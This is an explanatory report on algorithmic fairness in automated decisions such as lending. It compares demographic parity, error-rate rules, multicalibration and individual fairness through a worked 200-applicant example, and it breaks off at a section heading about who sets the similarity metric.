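# Demographic parity, individual fairness, and how fair algorithms produce unfair results together

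## How automated decisions are made and scored

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people are just, and how to measure and correct any unfairness. Banks, employers, universities and advertising platforms use statistical models to choose who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a job advertisement. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness for these decisions. This report focuses on demographic parity, which requires a decision maker to select the same share of every group, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. Group-based definitions go back to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in educational testing argued over biased exams. The standard definition of individual fairness dates from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011).

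Demographic parity and individual fairness both apply to a classifier, a rule that assigns each person an outcome, such as approve or refuse, and may use chance to do so. Much of the early research studied a single classifier used once. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the study of what happens when several classifiers, each of which passes a fairness test alone, act on the same people. Composition means combining classifiers so that a person's final outcome depends on more than one of them. For example, a student may be able to enrol only with both an offer of admission and enough financial aid.

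### From data to a decision

An automated decision starts from features, the recorded facts about an applicant. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes a list of the factors that its underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter (DU), considers. The list, *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), includes late payments, foreclosures and recent credit inquiries from the credit report. It also includes facts from other sources, such as savings, the ratio of debt to income and the type of property.

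A model then turns the features into a score. To build the model, a developer collects records of past borrowers' features and whether each borrower repaid, and a learning algorithm fits a formula that predicts repayment from the features. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares the ideal score to a lookup table that holds, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome being predicted. No lender has enough data to fill in such a table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm approximates it. A repayment score of 0.7 therefore means that about seventy of every hundred applicants with the same file will repay, but nothing in the file shows which seventy.

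Someone also has to choose what counts as repaying. In the Federal Reserve credit data that the same chapter analyses, a person was classed as performing badly if, during the study period, they fell at least 90 days behind on any account or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. A lender that cared mainly about how much money it eventually got back would want a different target and get different scores.

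In the last step, the decision maker approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold, or cutoff, and refuses the rest. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) describes threshold rules as common in practice and frequently optimal in well-behaved settings. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software required a sole borrower to have a credit score of at least 620. For new loan files, Fannie Mae then replaced that requirement with a cutoff on the software's own risk assessment, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). The company expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*.

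A better scoring model can change who gets approved. Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, has begun using a real-time model with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The new model approves some people whom its older models declined, including people with no FICO score, the best-known US credit score, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026).

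### Why some classifiers use chance

A classifier need not give the same applicant the same answer every time. Dwork and colleagues define a classifier as a randomised mapping, which gives each person a probability for each outcome and then draws the outcome at random using those probabilities. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, write d(x) for the chance of a favourable decision given features x, so d(x) = 0.4 means an applicant with those features has a 40% chance of approval. An ordinary threshold rule is the special case in which every d(x) is either 0 or 1.

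A loan cannot be half approved, so a rule that doesn't use chance must give two slightly different applicants either the same decision or opposite ones. The main reason to randomize decisions is that the lender can then give one applicant a 55% probability of approval and the other 50%.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a separate case for using chance to allocate scarce goods, such as jobs or donor organs. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that everyone with a claim to such a good deserves some chance of getting it, with better odds for a stronger claim. Always picking the top scorer gives the person just below no chance, however small the difference. Their second argument is about error. In one standard census dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that appear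 among both high and low earners, so ranking them strictly is partly guesswork, and a fixed rule makes its mistakes on the same people each time. Some public schools and medical schools have already admitted students by lottery, and US health care providers have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

The argument from scarcity is weaker for a lender that can fund every creditworthy applicant, because no applicant loses a loan to another. The argument from error applies to lenders as much as to anyone else. Either way, a lottery will sometimes pass over the stronger candidate, and Jain and colleagues treat the possible loss of accuracy as something to weigh against fairness.

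### Counting outcomes by group

A group, in this literature, is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, sex or religion, usually one on which there is a history of discrimination. Four rates describe how a classifier treats a group. In a lending setting they are:

- the base rate, the share of the group that would truly repay;
- the selection rate, the share of the group that gets a loan;
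- the true positive rate, the share that gets a loan among those who would repay;
- the false positive rate, the share that gets a loan among those who would default.

The true and false positive rates describe a lender's errors. One minus the true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. Many credit models predict default instead of repayment, so in those models "positive" means default, and false positives and false negatives swap places. Here "positive" always means repaying or getting the loan.

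A lender can calculate its selection rates from its own records. True and false positive rates are harder to calculate because they depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never finds out. All four rates are averages, and Carey and Wu point out in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) that measures of this kind offer a guarantee only to the average member of a group, not to any particular member.

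Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can hide a model's failures. The *Classification* chapter gives the example of a model that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is right nearly every time but useless for telling who is at risk.

### The lending example

In an invented example that later sections also use, a lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Its model is perfect in the sense that every score equals the applicant's true probability of repaying. The lender gains 0.4 units of money on a repaid loan, loses 0.6 on a default, and earns nothing on a refusal.

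For an applicant with repayment probability p, the expected profit on a loan is 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.6. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) uses the same form for a lender's utility, the gain weighted by p plus the loss weighted by 1 − p.

| Repayment probability | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
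| 0.9 | +0.3 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 10 | 30 |

Loans to people at 0.9 and 0.7 make money on average, and loans to people at 0.5 and 0.3 lose it. The lender therefore approves everyone at 0.7 or above. Group A brings in 40 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.1 = 15 and group B brings in 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1 = 8, for a total of 23. Every other cutoff earns less: 18 if the lender approves only people at 0.9, 18 if it approves everyone at 0.5 or above, and 6 if it approves everyone.

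*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the general version. It expresses the expected value of each of the two possible actions as a function of the applicant's risk. Both functions are straight lines, one rising and one falling, so they cross once, and the crossing point is the best cutoff. It depends only on the costs and benefits of the four possible results (a loan repaid, a loan in default, a good borrower refused, a bad borrower refused). With the numbers above, the best cutoff is a repayment probability of 0.6. Nobody in the example has a score between 0.5 and 0.7, so cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.7 produce the same decisions. Lending at random would not help this lender either, since giving each person at 0.5 a one-in-ten chance of a loan would lose it 0.01 per person on average.

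The cutoff depends on the lender's costs. A lender that wanted only to minimize wrong predictions would set it at one half. Real lenders have reason to set it higher, because the interest on a loan is small next to the sum at risk. The *Classification* chapter assumes, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. That ratio would put the cutoff at 6/7, or about 0.86, and only the people in the example with a 0.9 chance of repaying would get loans, 40% of A and 20% of B.

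The result also depends on several assumptions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) stresses that a single threshold is best only if the score closely approximates the true probability. Corbett-Davies and Goel add others: the costs are the same for every applicant, the lender cares about average profit, not risk, it has enough capital to fund every profitable loan, and one loan does not change the value of another. The example grants all of these assumptions so that anything that looks unfair in the outcome cannot be blamed on a bad model.

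The outcome for each group is as follows, with expected numbers of people in brackets.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 56% |
| Selection rate | 70% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 81% (57 of 70) | 57% (32 of 56) |
| False positive rate | 43% (13 of 30) | 18% (8 of 44) |
| Profit | 15 | 8 |

Group A's base rate and selection rate are both 70% by coincidence. The base rate is the share of people who would repay a loan, and the selection rate is the share who receive one. These are different sets of people, since 13 of A's 70 borrowers will default.

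### Two complaints

One complaint is that the groups' selection rates are 30 percentage points apart, while their base rates are 14 points apart. The cutoff widens the difference because more of B's applicants score just below it, with 30 people at 0.5 compared with 20 in A. In B, 24 of the 56 people who would repay get no loan, compared with 13 of 70 in A. Errors in the applicants' favour also differ, since someone in A who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan as someone in B who would default.

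Gaps between groups often appear even when the lender never looks at anyone's group, as in the lending example. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A simple scoring model that left out sensitive attributes still gave the disadvantaged group a selection rate 0.67 times that of the other applicants. A neural network predicted default better but lowered the ratio to 0.58, close to the lending example's 0.57 (40% over 70%). The Federal Reserve data, which cover about 174,000 Americans in 2003, show a similar pattern in error rates. With thresholds set to maximize profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice the rate for Black borrowers.

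Corbett-Davies and Goel would defend the lender because it holds everyone to one standard, and because an accurate score should produce unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups. That is a good answer to the charge that the lender's arithmetic is biased, but it doesn't address why B's applicants are less likely to repay, or whether the lender's decisions should fully reflect that difference.

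The other complaint is that a cutoff treats nearly identical applicants very differently, and it would apply even without group B. Suppose two more people apply, one with a repayment probability of 0.61 and the other with 0.59. The lender expects to make 0.01 on the first and lose 0.01 on the second, which is a tiny difference. Yet it always approves the first and rejects the second. The problem is worse in practice, because real scores are not accurate to the second decimal. Jain and colleagues point to cases where several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, so the decision for an applicant near the cutoff can depend on which model the lender happened to pick.

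Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cutoff gives opposite outcomes to some people with almost the same features. In their model, applicants can pay to improve their features, so people a little below the cutoff move up to it. This shifts the dividing line between acceptance and rejection down to the point where improvement stops being worth its cost, but people just on either side of that point still get opposite outcomes. The decision maker can avoid this by drawing the cutoff at random from a wide enough range, so that a small difference between two applicants makes only a small difference to their chances.

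## Demographic parity and other group fairness rules

The lender in the example approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and demographic parity is the rule that forbids such a gap. It requires a decision to be statistically independent of group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the rule as an equation between selection rates. With Ŷ = 1 for an approved loan and G for the applicant's group, it is:

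Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Two rates are almost never exactly equal, so researchers measure the gap as a difference or a ratio. In the lending example, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.57. Many papers allow some tolerance. For example, *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Denis and Pinot, 2025) counts a classifier as satisfying parity at level ρ if the difference is at most ρ. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives two common research conventions, a difference below 0.1 or a ratio of at least 0.8. The ratio threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines.

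The lender fails by both measures, but the measures can disagree when selection rates are low. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a difference of only one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5.

### Other group rules

Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as income. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that any group criterion can be assessed conditionally. The result depends heavily on what the auditor holds fixed. If the auditor holds the lender's own score fixed, the lender in the example already passes, because it approves everyone at 0.7 or above and nobody below, whatever their group.

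Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two rules that depend on whether people would repay. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender breaks both rules, with true positive rates of 81% and 57% and false positive rates of 43% and 18%.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The lender's score is calibrated by construction. Predictive parity is a similar rule for yes-or-no decisions, and requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. The lender nearly satisfies it, since 81% of approved applicants repay in one group and 80% in the other.

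Suppose the lender now adopts demographic parity by cutting group A's loans to 40 and leaving group B's unchanged. The best 40 applicants in A all have a 0.9 chance of repaying, so we can expect 36 of them to repay.

| Rate | A, one cutoff | B, one cutoff | A, 40% each | B, 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 81% | 57% | 51% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 18% | 13% | 18% |
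| Share of approved who repay | 81% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Selection rates are now equal, but borrowers who would repay are now slightly less likely to get a loan in group A than in group B. There are 70 such borrowers in A and 56 in B, so the same number of loans reaches a smaller share of them in A. Predictive parity nearly held before, but it no longer does.

### Why the rules conflict

This conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's false positives, meaning people labelled high risk who do not reoffend. It found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, and several academics replied that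 a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, describes the dispute as one between two definitions of fairness: separation, which requires equal error rates, and sufficiency, which requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group.

Chouldechova showed that both sides' findings could be true at once, and that one largely explained the other. Any classifier's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of people labelled positive who really are positive (PPV).

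FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting people. A group of N people has p × TPR × N true positives. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by (1 − p) × N, the number of people who are actually negative, gives the false positive rate. If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. For example, if the lender had a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 60% in both groups, its false positive rate would be 35% in A and 19% in B. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

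Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. Let y be the average score of the repayers and x that of the defaulters. If the score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. For the two groups in the lending example, that gives:

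0.7y + 0.3x = 0.7

0.56y + 0.44x = 0.56

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both equations, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning perfect prediction. The lender's score is calibrated but imperfect, so it must violate balance. Repayers' scores average 0.76 in group A but 0.65 in group B.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets all three conditions, such as one that gives everyone the same number, and a useful score may still violate balance. Outside these exceptions, the theorem applies whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that allowing small violations helps little, since a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

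Demographic parity has the same problem when applied to scores, where it is called independence and requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same for each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of separation, sufficiency and independence. A lender can still approve each group at the same rate while keeping a calibrated score, by using a different cutoff for each group, as in the 40% example. The paper also proves that, if the groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of group criteria leaves some other criterion violated.

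How much the impossibility results matter depends on whether each rule is worth satisfying. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as could be expected a year ahead, but the days that turned out sunny had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. The example is a good defence of calibration where base rates are facts of nature, but a weaker one in lending or policing, where past discrimination may have produced the difference in base rates or distorted the records of it.

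*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the fairness rule to suit the decision. Equal false positive rates suit detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, while calibration suits a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. Green thinks the dilemma comes from judging one decision in isolation, and would reduce the disparities that lead to different base rates and the harm of an unfavourable decision. Both changes would make the choice of rule less important, but a lender assessing applications today still has to pick a cutoff.

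### How developers enforce parity

Developers can enforce parity before, during or after training. Before training, they change the data. *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification Without Discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) surveys four techniques: removing the sensitive attribute, changing some of the recorded outcomes ("massaging"), giving records different weights, and resampling them.

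Reweighing gives each record a weight equal to the expected share of its combination of group and outcome divided by the observed share, according to the documentation of the Holistic AI software library. The expected share is what the share would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose the 200 applicants in the example were past borrowers. Half belong to B and 63% of all borrowers repaid, so B repayers would be expected to make up 31.5% of borrowers. They actually make up 28%, so each gets a weight of 31.5/28 = 1.125. Repayers in A get 0.9, and defaulters get 1.23 in A and 0.84 in B. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 63%.

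Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates, because other features may still differ between the groups. Equalising base rates can also make a model look fairer than it is. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. Their models appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

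Developers can build the constraint into the learning problem during training. Agarwal and colleagues do so in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes their method as a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner trains a classifier on examples whose weights reflect both the penalty for an error and the effect on the parity gap. The auditor then finds the largest violation and increases its weight for the next round. For demographic parity, the auditor's weights amount to one number per group, positive or negative, which lowers or raises the learner's penalty for approvals in that group. The result is a randomised classifier that mixes the classifiers from different rounds. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that in one version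 the gap between two groups is at most twice a bound set by the developer.

After training, the developer can leave the model alone and give each group its own cutoff:

1. Train a score in the usual way, on past applicants with recorded outcomes.
2. Score a recent set of applicants and sort them by group. This step needs no outcomes.
3. Choose one selection rate r for every group.
4. Within each group, go down the ranking from the highest score and set the cutoff at the score where the share of the group reaches r.
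5. Approve everyone above their group's cutoff and refuse everyone below it. If several people have exactly the cutoff score, approve each of them with whatever probability brings the group's rate to r.

In the lending example, the lender approves 110 of 200 applicants, so it could keep the same number of loans by setting the selection rate r at 55% in both groups. Group A has 40 people with a score of 0.9 and needs 15 more approvals, so its cutoff is 0.7 and each of the 30 people at that score has a 50% chance of a loan. Group B has 40 people at 0.7 or above and also needs 15 more approvals, so its cutoff is 0.5 and each of the 30 people at that score has a 50% chance. An applicant with a score of 0.7 is therefore certain to get a loan in group B but has only a 50% chance in group A.

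Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025), in *Set to Be Fair*, studied a more general problem, in which a classifier may return several labels at once. They proved that, under a smoothness condition on the scores, the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity sets its cutoffs at the same quantile of each group's scores. In practice, they add a tiny amount of random noise to each score to avoid ties.

Hardt and colleagues use similar cutoffs for equal opportunity, but setting them requires recorded outcomes to estimate the true positive rates. In the lending example, the lender could keep its decisions for B unchanged, approve everyone in A at 0.9, and give those at 0.7 a 19% chance of approval. True positive rates would then be 57% in both groups, with selection rates of 46% and 40%. Equalized odds is harder because two rates must match. For each group, Hardt and colleagues plot the true positive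 rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. They choose a point that every group can reach, if necessary by switching at random between two cutoffs. The group for which the score works worst limits overall performance, which gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

The evidence favours adjusting an accurate model after training, at least when the goal is equal error rates. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt trained more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks. In every case, they could match the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates by adjusting the output of the most accurate model.

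Group cutoffs can increase disparity when the original gap is small. Narla applied them in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. They reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the original parity gap was above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap was below 0.05. In the other five large-gap cases, the cutoffs did reduce disparity when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on held-out data, so small samples and overfitting probably explain much of the problem.

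Group cutoffs also require the decision maker to know and use each applicant's group, even though US law on disparate treatment aims to prevent people from being treated differently because of attributes such as race.

### The case for parity

Say and colleagues point out that demographic parity, unlike other fairness notions, can be checked and enforced without labelled data. That matters to a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It matters even more when the labels are unreliable. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) combines labels from annotators who may be biased, and uses demographic parity because it can be applied without knowing the true labels. Equal opportunity would be hard to defend there, because measuring it would mean trusting the annotators' view of who deserves a favourable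 outcome.

Parity also keeps selection rates equal no matter which proxies for group membership a model uses. A model that never sees an applicant's sex or race can often infer it from other features, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encodings. For example, deleting the "sex" and "interested in men/women" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely fails to hide that someone is gay, because the person's friendships can reveal it. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, under exact parity, knowing someone's outcome gives no information about their group. With the lender's original cutoff, 64% of borrowers belonged to A, so a loan was weak evidence of membership in A. With equal selection rates, the share is 50%.

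The case for parity is stronger in some settings than in others. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where the law or an institution's own goals may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object that parity would rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would violate parity by approving 70% of A and 56% of B. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks the difference reflects only a fair measure of ability to repay, but someone who thinks past injustice caused the difference may accept that consequence. Parity also usually reduces profit.

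### Three ways parity can fail

Dwork and colleagues describe three cases in which a decision maker satisfies parity and still treats people badly. They call the first reduced utility. Suppose the most talented students in a minority group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer unaware of this difference looks for talent among people who studied economics. It may hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's best candidates. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding that information from the employer would not help.

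In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision maker selects the wrong members of a group, and their poor results then seem to justify future discrimination. The lender that approves 40% of each group could approve the best 40 people in A and the worst 40 in B, who are the 30 with a 0.3 chance of repaying and 10 of those with a 0.5 chance. Selection rates would be equal, but 90% of A's borrowers would repay and only 35% of B's. A self-fulfilling prophecy can also arise without malice if a lender picks at random from a group it knows little about. Dwork and colleagues report a similar practice at some firms where auditors check how many minority candidates get interviews. The firms invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest.

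Checking for equal opportunity would expose the lender's trick, because only 25% of good borrowers in B would get a loan, compared with 51% in A. The post-training algorithm above also avoids the trick if the score ranks people accurately within each group. Hardt and colleagues warn that the score may not do this for a group with little training data.

The third failure, subset targeting, is harder to avoid. A rule can satisfy parity for a group but not for smaller groups within it. An advertiser can show an advertisement to members of a minority who are likely to want the product and to members of the majority who are not. Both groups see it at the same rate, but almost everyone who clicks belongs to the minority. Dwork and colleagues also imagine an advertiser that wants to reach people with AIDS and must satisfy parity for people who are HIV-positive. It can show its advertisement to the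 right share of HIV-positive people while choosing mainly those who have AIDS.

### Fairness over many subgroups

A natural reply to subset targeting is to require parity for the subsets too. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, consider a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier that approves every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man has a 50% selection rate for each sex and each race. Ordinary methods can produce similar patterns in real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms often satisfy fairness criteria for single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations of attributes.

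Kearns and colleagues therefore define parity over a large family of overlapping subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require that the product not exceed a tolerance. This weighting keeps tiny samples from dominating the audit, but it also gives small groups little protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population could have a selection rate 50 percentage points below the average and still pass.

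Checking such a rule is difficult because the number of subgroups grows rapidly with the number of attributes. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, subgroups defined by which attributes a person has. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance in noisy data. No known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do this, but standard learning methods often succeed in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods in a game between a learner and an auditor that searches for the worst-treated subgroup. On a dataset about communities and crime, they approximately equalised false positive rates across every subgroup that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define, while keeping the classifiers accurate enough to be useful.

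Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, does the same for calibration by requiring a score to be approximately calibrated on every subgroup in a chosen family. To see why ordinary calibration is not enough, suppose the lender gives everyone in group B a score of 0.56. The score is calibrated for B as a whole, since 56% of its members would repay. But with a cutoff of 0.6, the lender refuses all of them, including the 20 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying. If some simple combination of features identifies those 20, multicalibration forbids giving them a score of 0.56. The algorithm repeatedly finds a subgroup whose scores are too high or too low on average and corrects them, until every subgroup in the family is within tolerance.

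Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that they can make any predictor multicalibrated without making it less accurate, because each correction moves the scores closer to the truth. But multicalibration does not ensure demographic parity. The lender's original score equals each applicant's true probability of repaying, so it is perfectly multicalibrated, yet it led to selection rates of 70% and 40%. Multicalibration also does not correct biased records, because it measures every score against the outcomes in the data.

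Scale has been a practical limit. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, which gave roughly 14 to 28 subgroups. Larger deployments now exist. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that works without specified protected groups, and report that hundreds of production models at Meta use it.

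No method can protect every possible subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and nobody can identify that set until the outcomes are known. Guaranteeing fairness to each person requires something that group statistics can't supply, such as a judgment about which people are alike.

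## Individual fairness and the similarity metric

Dwork and colleagues express the judgment about which people are alike for a given task as a similarity metric d, a function that assigns a distance to every pair of people. A distance near 0 means the two are almost interchangeable for the task, and a distance near 1 means they are very different. If M(x) stands for the chances that a classifier M gives person x, the classifier is individually fair when every pair of people x and y satisfies:

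D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how differently the classifier treats the two people. The requirement is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The distance between two people sets a maximum difference in how a lender may treat them, but no minimum, so a lender that approves everyone or refuses everyone is individually fair.

The usual choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's chances of each outcome. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this equals the difference in their chances of approval. If one applicant has an 80% chance of approval and another has a 50% chance, their chances of approval and refusal each differ by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3.

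### The lending example under the rule

Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities. Applicants at 0.7 and 0.5 are then 0.2 apart. Under the lender's cutoff, the first is certain to get a loan and the second has no chance, so their approval chances differ by 1.0, which breaks the rule. The last column of the table shows approval chances that satisfy it.

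| Repayment probability | Approval chance with the cutoff | Individually fair approval chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the last column, any two applicants' chances differ by exactly the distance between them. The chances of the applicants at 0.61 and 0.59, who received opposite decisions under the cutoff, could differ by at most two percentage points.

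If the lender didn't use chance in its decisions, it could satisfy the rule only by treating everyone the same. Opposite decisions differ by 1, which is more than the 0.2 difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.7, so applicants with those scores must get the same decision. The same applies to 0.7 and 0.5, and to 0.5 and 0.3, so applicants at all four scores must get the same decision. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that if people's features vary continuously with no gaps, the only individually fair rules that don't use chance give everyone the same decision.

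Whether a classifier counts as individually fair depends on the metric and its scale, so the label means little unless both are known. If a regulator multiplied every distance by five, applicants at 0.7 and 0.5 would be 1.0 apart, and the original cutoff would satisfy the fairness condition for all 200 applicants. Many later papers write this scale as a separate constant L and require the difference in treatment to be at most L × d(x, y).

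Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter choice for D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome. If one person has a 2% chance of seeing a rare job offer and another has a 1% chance, total variation is only 0.01, but the ratio measure is about 0.69. The chances in the table would fail under the ratio measure, because applicants at 0.9 have no chance of refusal while those at 0.7 have a 20% chance, which makes the ratio infinite.

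### Choosing among fair rules

Many classifiers can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for the same metric, and the decision maker may pick the one it prefers. Dwork and colleagues set this choice up as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are each person's chances of each outcome. The program minimises the decision maker's average expected loss, subject to the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people, which means 19,900 pairs for 200 applicants.

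The approval chances in the table are the lender's solution to this program. Approving everyone is profitable overall, so the lender raises all the chances together until the best applicants' chance reaches 1. Each drop in chances from one score to the next lower one then saves more on bad loans than it loses on good ones, so the lender makes each drop as large as the rule allows. The lender earns less than it did with the cutoff, and the gap between the groups' selection rates narrows but does not close.

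The program also lets a company pursue its own goals without anyone having to trust it. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. Capital One used these groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. In their scheme, the network holds the personal data and enforces the metric, while the card company only states how much it values showing each card to each kind of person.

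Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, object to relying on chance. Random noise makes decisions less informative, and enough of it turns a decision into a lottery in which qualifications don't matter. They consider such a lottery arguably unfair in itself. The lending example shows the problem, since people with a 30% chance of repaying now have a 40% chance of getting a loan. A larger scale for the metric would reduce the randomness but would also permit larger differences in how similar people are treated.

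### Later processing and privacy

If a classifier is individually fair, any later decision based only on its output is also individually fair. Suppose a fair classifier assigns applicants to credit tiers, and another department sets interest rates by looking only at the tier. Two applicants with similar chances of each tier will have similar chances of each interest rate, because the department has no other information to tell them apart. The guarantee no longer holds if the department goes back to the applicants' files, and it does not extend to decisions that combine several fair outputs.

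Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of their definition of individual fairness. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics from a database, and it requires that adding or removing one person's record barely change the probability of any published result. The Lipschitz condition is exactly ε-differential privacy when databases replace people, D is the ratio measure, and the distance between two databases is a small number ε times the number of records by which they differ.

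The connection lets fairness researchers use existing tools. One of them, the exponential mechanism, treats each person like someone drawn at random from the population, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. It is much faster than the linear program. Dwork and colleagues prove that its average error stays bounded if people differ in only a few independent ways, but that in some populations the error of any fair rule must grow with the number of ways they differ.

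### Who sets the metric

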